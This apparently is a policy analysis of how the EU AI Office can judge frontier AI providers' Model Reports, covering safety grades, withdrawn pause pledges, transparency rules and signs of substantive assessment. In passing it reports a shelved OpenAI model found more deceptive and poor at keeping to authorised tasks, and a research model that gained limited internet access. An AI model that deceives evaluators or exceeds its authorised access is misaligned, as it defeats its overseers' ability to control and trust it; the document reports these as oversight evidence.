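| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
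| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The seven reviewers included academics and the head of a campaign group, and the institute also campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only averages, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The index also covers matters well outside the Code, such as military contracts.

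The spread between companies, from B+ to F, is more informative than any single grade. By contrast, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy rated no platform above "limited" on anything. The two scales aren't comparable, but the index suggests the forecast could be wrong about Anthropic and right about xAI. The top three companies also did better on sharing information than on assessing risk. If that is right, persuading them to publish more would not be enough.

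Mistral is the only company in the index based in the EU, and it ranked last. This counts against the expectation that EU law will raise standards by itself. However, the evidence predates the AI Office's enforcement powers. It is also largely public, so Mistral may have given the Office a Framework that the reviewers never saw.

### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, from 28 September, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

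This is the best public evidence against claim (d), which predicts that assessments change no decisions. OpenAI gave up the planned launch of a major model and accepted some embarrassment over the reason. A company hiding a commercial decision would probably have chosen a less embarrassing excuse than deception. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short.

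It is much less clear that the EU influenced the decision. Jain referred to the company's own standards. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests five weeks before the news broke, and a Commission spokesperson had mentioned possible recalls on 11 September. The timing is consistent with regulatory pressure, but OpenAI also had good reason to be careful after the Hugging Face breach. The Code's launch rule would have required the same decision if the tests put the model outside OpenAI's criteria for acceptable risk, so one can't separate the legal duty from the company's own policy.

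Under the EU system, a provider must submit a Model Report when it places a model on the market. OpenAI never placed GPT-6.1 Astra on the market, so the assessment that had the clearest effect may never reach the AI Office as a Model Report. Officials who judged the system by these reports alone would see only the models that passed.

OpenAI described further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now requires a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a review both before a model moves from research to use by staff and before release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

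The review before staff use covers a stage that a Model Report can miss. It also matches the July index's recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. EU influence is more plausible here than in the Astra decision, because the Commission was asking OpenAI that same month how it had changed its risk assessments and safety practices after the summer's incidents, and the company needed an answer. But an escaped model would have been reason enough to act even without EU pressure.

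### Pledges that companies withdrew

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic made a firm promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

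The same version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also introduced the Risk Reports, with procedures for outside review, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Readers may well learn more about the company's risks than they did before. But a company can publish an excellent report on a dangerous model and still release the model, which the old promise was meant to prevent.

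Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that the company had broken its word. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, each with the changes marked, so readers can at least see what changed. Stelling and colleagues had found earlier revisions across the industry that weakened commitments without clear justification.

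The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

Google DeepMind's rules allow it to consider what rival models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards. But if several companies reason this way, one careless launch can lower the standard for all of them, even if each is right about its own release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, warns that standards could fall suddenly in this way, or through small steps that nobody notices. The AI Office is better placed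 than any company to notice such a decline, because it receives reports from all the signatories.

Anthropic withdrew its pledge more than six months after its EU duties began to apply, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The pledge was voluntary, so Anthropic didn't need the EU's permission to withdraw it. The Code's launch rule remains, and a company can't remove it by revising its own policy, but it can still revise its criteria for "acceptable".

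The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The Code only partly addresses that concern. It binds every signatory to the same procedure but sets no common capability level at which they would all have to stop.

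## Signs of which outcome is emerging, and who can see them

Critics found the faults in the platforms' risk reports by reading them, but very few people outside the AI Office and the companies can read a Model Report. Judging whether AI providers are repeating the platforms' failures therefore requires knowing which evidence would reveal it and who can see that evidence.

### What each law makes public

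Under the DSA text in Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*, a very large platform must publish its audit report, risk assessment results, safeguards and response to the auditor within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove passages that would reveal confidential information, weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. But it must then send the complete version to the Commission and its national regulator and explain the removals.

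The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly in its guidance on the reports. A company should black out text visibly instead of silently deleting it, and it can't claim that a whole report is confidential. Unjustified redactions can breach the DSA. But the rule ties publication to the yearly audit, and the first audits came a year after the duties began. On the Commission's reading, the companies therefore did not have to publish their 2023 assessments, though it encouraged them to.

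Confidentiality is the norm under the AI Act. *Article 78*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and its own investigations. A provider may publish its Model Report, and the Code mentions a public link as one way of giving the report to the AI Office. But Measure 10.2, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, calls for publishing only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The provider may leave out sensitive details, and needs no summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The measure does not specify who decides when a summary is necessary, so in practice the provider decides first.

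The two laws also differ on what the regulator must disclose. Article 80 of the DSA requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, with the company's name and any penalty (Prighter, *Article 80 Publication of decisions*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs proceedings against AI providers, contains no such duty. The Commission would probably announce a large fine anyway, since publicity helps deter other companies, but it could much more easily keep a request to rewrite one chapter of a report quiet. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, Virkkunen did not say which companies had received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

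The Code also provides for no equivalent of the DSA's yearly public overview of risks. That overview draws on the platforms' own assessments and audits, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

If the Commission has said nothing about the quality of any Model Report by the summer of 2027, its silence will be almost no evidence for either outcome. The public would see the same silence if the reports were thorough, if officials had serious faults corrected in private, if they accepted weak reports, or if they did not have time to read them.

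### The case for confidentiality and the case against

A Model Report describes how the model performs without its safeguards and where those safeguards fall short, which could help an attacker. It also outlines the techniques the provider plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, which could help a competitor. If providers had to publish their reports in full, their lawyers would probably reduce these passages to generalities, and the AI Office would learn less.

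Secrecy can also protect an investigation. Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* reports that some participants at a March 2025 workshop of researchers and campaigners defended the Commission for saying little about its DSA cases. They thought that revealing too much too soon could damage a case, as it can in competition law.

Others at the workshop worried that officials and platforms were making informal deals and that nobody else would learn the results. Confidential Model Reports raise the same suspicion, and the AI Office can't easily dispel it without showing what it received. CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024) argues that outsiders need the documents to check that an assessment is more than a "tick box" exercise. It also calls for companies to explain how an assessment influenced the design of their services, which is the subject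 of claim (d).

The platforms' record supports the campaigners. Outside reviewers supplied nearly all the detailed criticism of the reports, while the regulators' first overview avoided judging any platform's compliance. The Temu case also showed that a company may not be candid even when it sends its assessment to the regulator in private.

AI providers could follow the DSA's compromise, in which the regulator gets the full report and the public gets a version with visible, justified cuts. This would work badly for biological weapons, where the cuts might remove most of the evidence. It would work much better for discrimination or mental health, because a criminal gains little from knowing how often a model rejects job applicants with foreign names. Secrecy is therefore hardest to justify for the risks that would be reported worst if the middle position is right.

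The AI Office could also publish totals, such as how many Model Reports included a test for discrimination. Article 78, which protects confidential information, would not obviously prevent this. But with only 5 to 15 providers, a total could sometimes identify a company.

### Who can look inside

Some people outside the AI Office can see part of the evidence. Independent evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, under Measure 7.4 of the Code. A company's employees can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and firms that build products on a model have their own reporting channel, according to Mätzler. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if the panel gives good reasons (Article 91, Springlex 2024). Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

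The AI Office is best placed to see these signs because it can test models itself. Under the July 2026 rules, it can demand as much access to a model as the provider gives its own employees, and it can make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see what officials are testing. Suppose a provider's Model Report gives a score of 30% on a set of hacking tasks and the Office's testers get 55%. Officials will know that the provider failed to bring out the model's full abilities or reported the results badly, but outsiders won't find out unless someone tells them.

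### Ten signs

The table contrasts an outcome in which Model Reports are compliance documents with one in which they are substantive, meaning that a reader can check their conclusions against evidence. Officials should apply the first four signs to each risk separately, because the same company can write a substantive chapter on cyber offence and an empty one on democratic processes.

| Sign and what to measure | If reports are compliance documents | If reports are substantive | Who can observe it | When |
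|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reused text:** how much of the findings matches an earlier report or another company's | A lot, even where models or risks differ | Little, though descriptions of method may match | AI Office; anyone, for system cards and published Frameworks | Each release |
| **Ratings backed by data:** share of ratings tied to a result and a cutoff | Low | High | AI Office; partly, readers of system cards | Each release |
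| **Failure conditions:** share that a later test or event could show to be met | Low, with phrases such as "significant change" | High, with figures or named events | AI Office | Each release and update |
| **Updates after incidents:** time taken, and whether the reasoning changed | Slow, with the old reasoning kept | Prompt, with reasons for changing or keeping the estimate | AI Office; the public may see only the incident | After each serious incident |
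| **Changed releases:** launches that a test result delayed, restricted or stopped | Almost none | Some, including small changes | Company staff; AI Office; sometimes the press | Irregular |
| **Unspecified risks:** share that the provider rejected without a test | Nearly all, in similar words | Fewer, each with specific reasons | AI Office | Each full assessment |
| **Outside evaluators' reports:** whether criticism appears and what the company did about it | Narrow tests, with criticism missing or unanswered | Disagreements described and answered | Evaluators and AI Office; the public if evaluators publish | At release and in the following months |
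| **Framework assessments:** breaches of its own Framework that a company records | None, year after year | Some, with plans to correct them | Company; AI Office on request | Yearly |
| **Returned reports:** chapters that the AI Office rejects or sends back | Many if officials are strict, none if they are lax | Few | AI Office and provider | Usually unannounced |
| **Corrective measures and fines:** the legal ground for each | Inadequate assessment | Other grounds, or none | AI Office and provider; the public if the Commission announces them | Probably from 2027 |

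### Signs that separate the outcomes well

Failure conditions, which state what would make a risk rating no longer hold, are probably the most useful sign. A specific one exposes the provider to being proved wrong, so a company that only wanted to look compliant would have good reason to leave it out. For example, a Model Report might rate the risk of cyber offence acceptable unless the model completes at least four of ten simulated network intrusions. Three months later, an outside tester with better tools might get the same model to complete five. Under the Code, that result would be a reason to update the report, and officials could check whether the provider did so and whether it added safeguards.

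A provider that includes an evaluator's criticism and explains its response also gives strong evidence, since leaving the criticism out would have been more comfortable. The absence of an outside evaluation is weaker evidence because the Code allows exceptions, and officials would first have to check whether the provider qualified for one.

How providers treat unspecified risks is the best test of the middle position, because excellent chapters on weapons and cyber offence would fit both that position and the more optimistic one. If several providers also tested their models for discrimination without being told to, that would be strong evidence against the middle position, whereas if they all dismissed discrimination in a paragraph, that would be strong evidence against the more optimistic one.

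Changes to releases are the most direct evidence on claim (d), but they are hard to interpret, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra showed. The Code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their assessments, so officials can ask when those decisions were made. A company with no alarming results may have had nothing to change. But if a company fixed its launch date in May, received an alarming result in June and launched on the planned day in July with the same safeguards, it will need to explain what the result changed.

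### Signs that can mislead

A report's length is a poor guide to its quality. Snapchat's first platform risk report was more than five times as long as LinkedIn's, but of the two companies, only LinkedIn tried to define "systemic". The platforms' three rounds of reports showed that polish is no better a guide.

Officials would learn more from counting the results that could have changed a report's conclusions than from counting tests. A report with 60 evaluations looks more scientific than one with six, but a provider could reach 60 by adding saturated benchmarks, or could run 58 of them on cyber offence and none on manipulation.

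A check for reused text should leave out the Code's headings and standard descriptions of methods. A long match in the findings is still a bad sign, but a low match is weak evidence of quality, because an AI provider's own model could reword last year's empty paragraph in seconds. Comparison would be easier if companies used formats that software can read. Albert suggested this for platforms after finding that only Wikipedia had published its first assessment as an ordinary web page.

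The number of reports returned and fines imposed depends on the regulator as well as on the quality of the reports. If the AI Office returns eight reports one year and two the next, the providers may have improved, or the officials may have become busier or more lenient. A single returned report is easier to interpret, because it shows that the Office read it and found it inadequate. The closest known case involves documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer's incidents. Euronews reported that the Office found them insufficient, but nothing public suggests that they were Model Reports.

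The legal ground for a fine matters more than the amount. A fine for an inadequate assessment, like Temu's, would show a great deal about how well a company assesses risk, but the Commission can also fine a company for things that show little about this, such as answering a request three weeks late.

### How far one sign should move an opinion

An example with invented numbers can show how much a good sign should change an official's view. Suppose she thinks a provider's reports are equally likely to be substantive or to be compliance documents. She then looks for a failure condition that a test could check, which she would expect to find in 80% of substantive reports and 30% of compliance documents.

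Picture 100 such providers. Fifty write substantive reports, and 40 of those reports contain a checkable condition. The other 50 write compliance documents, of which 15 contain one. The official will therefore find a checkable condition in 55 cases, and in 40 of them the report is substantive:

40 ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 73%

Finding the condition raises her estimate from 50% to about 73%. If she doesn't find it, 10 substantive reports and 35 compliance documents remain, and her estimate falls to about 22%. The condition is about 2.7 times (80 ÷ 30) as likely to appear in a substantive report as in a compliance document, so finding it changes the odds from even to about 2.7 to 1 in favor of a substantive report.

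Her conclusion also depends on her starting estimate. On discrimination, she might think at first that a substantive chapter is only 20% likely. The same sign would then raise her estimate to 40%, so she would still think a compliance document more likely.

A second sign of equal strength would raise the first estimate from 73% to about 88%, but only if the two signs were independent. If they always appeared together, the second would add nothing. They often won't be independent, because a careful team, or a consultant who knows what officials look for, is likely to produce both precise conditions and well-supported ratings.

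Public silence from the Commission is much weaker evidence by the same method. Suppose the Commission would stay silent for six months in 90% of cases where the reports were good and, because it usually handles problems privately, in 80% of cases where they were poor. Six months of silence would then raise a 50% estimate that the reports are good to only about 53%.

Signs also become less useful once companies learn what they are. If providers of compliance documents began adding checkable conditions for show, so that 60% of their reports contained one instead of 30%, finding one would raise the official's estimate to only 57%. She would then have to check whether the conditions were set so high that no plausible result would meet them. What a provider does after a condition is met would be harder to fake, because the provider would have to change a safeguard or defend not changing it.

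### The calendar

Several dates in the coming year will produce new evidence, though much of it will reach only the AI Office.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Possible formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether the case concerns risk assessment |
| Late February 2027 | Temu's interim risk assessment under the DSA | Whether a fine leads to better evidence |
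| March to May 2027 | Six months after the releases of September to November 2026 | Updated Model Reports, or the use of an exception |
| Throughout 2027 | Yearly Framework assessments, on each company's own dates | Breaches recorded and risk tiers revised |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 | Whether reports fit what is known about those models |
| 2 December 2027 | Start of fundamental rights assessments by some organisations that use high-risk AI | Evidence of discrimination that providers did not look for |

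Outsiders could learn the most from the first event. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, although a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If the Commission brings such a case, it will have to explain what an adequate assessment would have covered, and other providers will study the explanation.

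The platforms offer an earlier comparison, since the reports they published by 1 December 2026 are the first set since the Temu fine in May. Reviewers can compare them with the three rounds that ECNL examined, whose five main gaps EDRi summarises, to see whether the companies now support their ratings. If they don't, that would weaken the hope that one fine can change how a whole industry writes its reports.

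#### Six-monthly updates

The duty to update Model Reports every six months covers only models that are among a provider's most capable. A provider can also skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so an update could fall due in March 2027. But the company had released Mythos 5.2 by late November, and by March it may no longer count Opus 5.5 among its most capable models. A missing update is therefore a bad sign only if the provider was required to make one.

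Updates after an incident will often reveal more. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must send further information at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the updated Model Report.

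Officials can then compare the final incident report with the updated Model Report. If the incident report attributes the incident to weak containment, but the Model Report's description of containment hasn't changed, the provider has probably treated its risk assessment as a formality.

#### Yearly Framework assessments

A signatory must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months, starting from when it placed its model on the market. For a company that released its first covered model in the autumn of 2025, the first assessment was due in the autumn of 2026. The company must assess whether its Framework suits the models it expects to offer over the next year, and list any times it failed to follow the Framework, with reasons.

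That list could be very informative, but the Code does not explicitly require companies to send it to the AI Office. Companies must send the Office any updated Framework within five business days of approving it, with a log of what changed and why. Officials who want the assessment itself will have to ask for it. They should be suspicious of a perfect record, because a company that releases a model every two months and lists no departures from its own procedures may not be checking carefully.

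#### Older models in August 2027

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2025 the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market.

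Reports on such models will be unusually easy to check because by then people will have used the models for more than two years, whereas a launch-day report has no record of use to be checked against. If a provider writes that criminals are unlikely to get much help from an older model, officials can compare this with recorded misuse. If it says its safeguards are robust, they can look up how often researchers got round them. But providers may withdraw many older models before the deadline, and the ones they keep may be those with the fewest problems.

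The older models also affect the assessment of newer ones. The Code lets a provider use a model from before the Code's publication as a "safe reference model" if the model meets certain other conditions, even though it never went through the full assessment. A newer model that qualifies as similarly safe needs neither an outside evaluator nor a public summary. A weak report on a 2025 model could therefore reduce scrutiny of several later models. Officials would have to check the older model before accepting the comparison.

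#### How long to wait for a verdict

Fines will come later than most of the other signs. At the pace of the Temu case, proceedings opened in January 2027 would end in August 2028. The Commission can act faster in an emergency, and may temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. But it has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. So a provider not fined by the end of 2027 may still be fined for a report it wrote in 2026.
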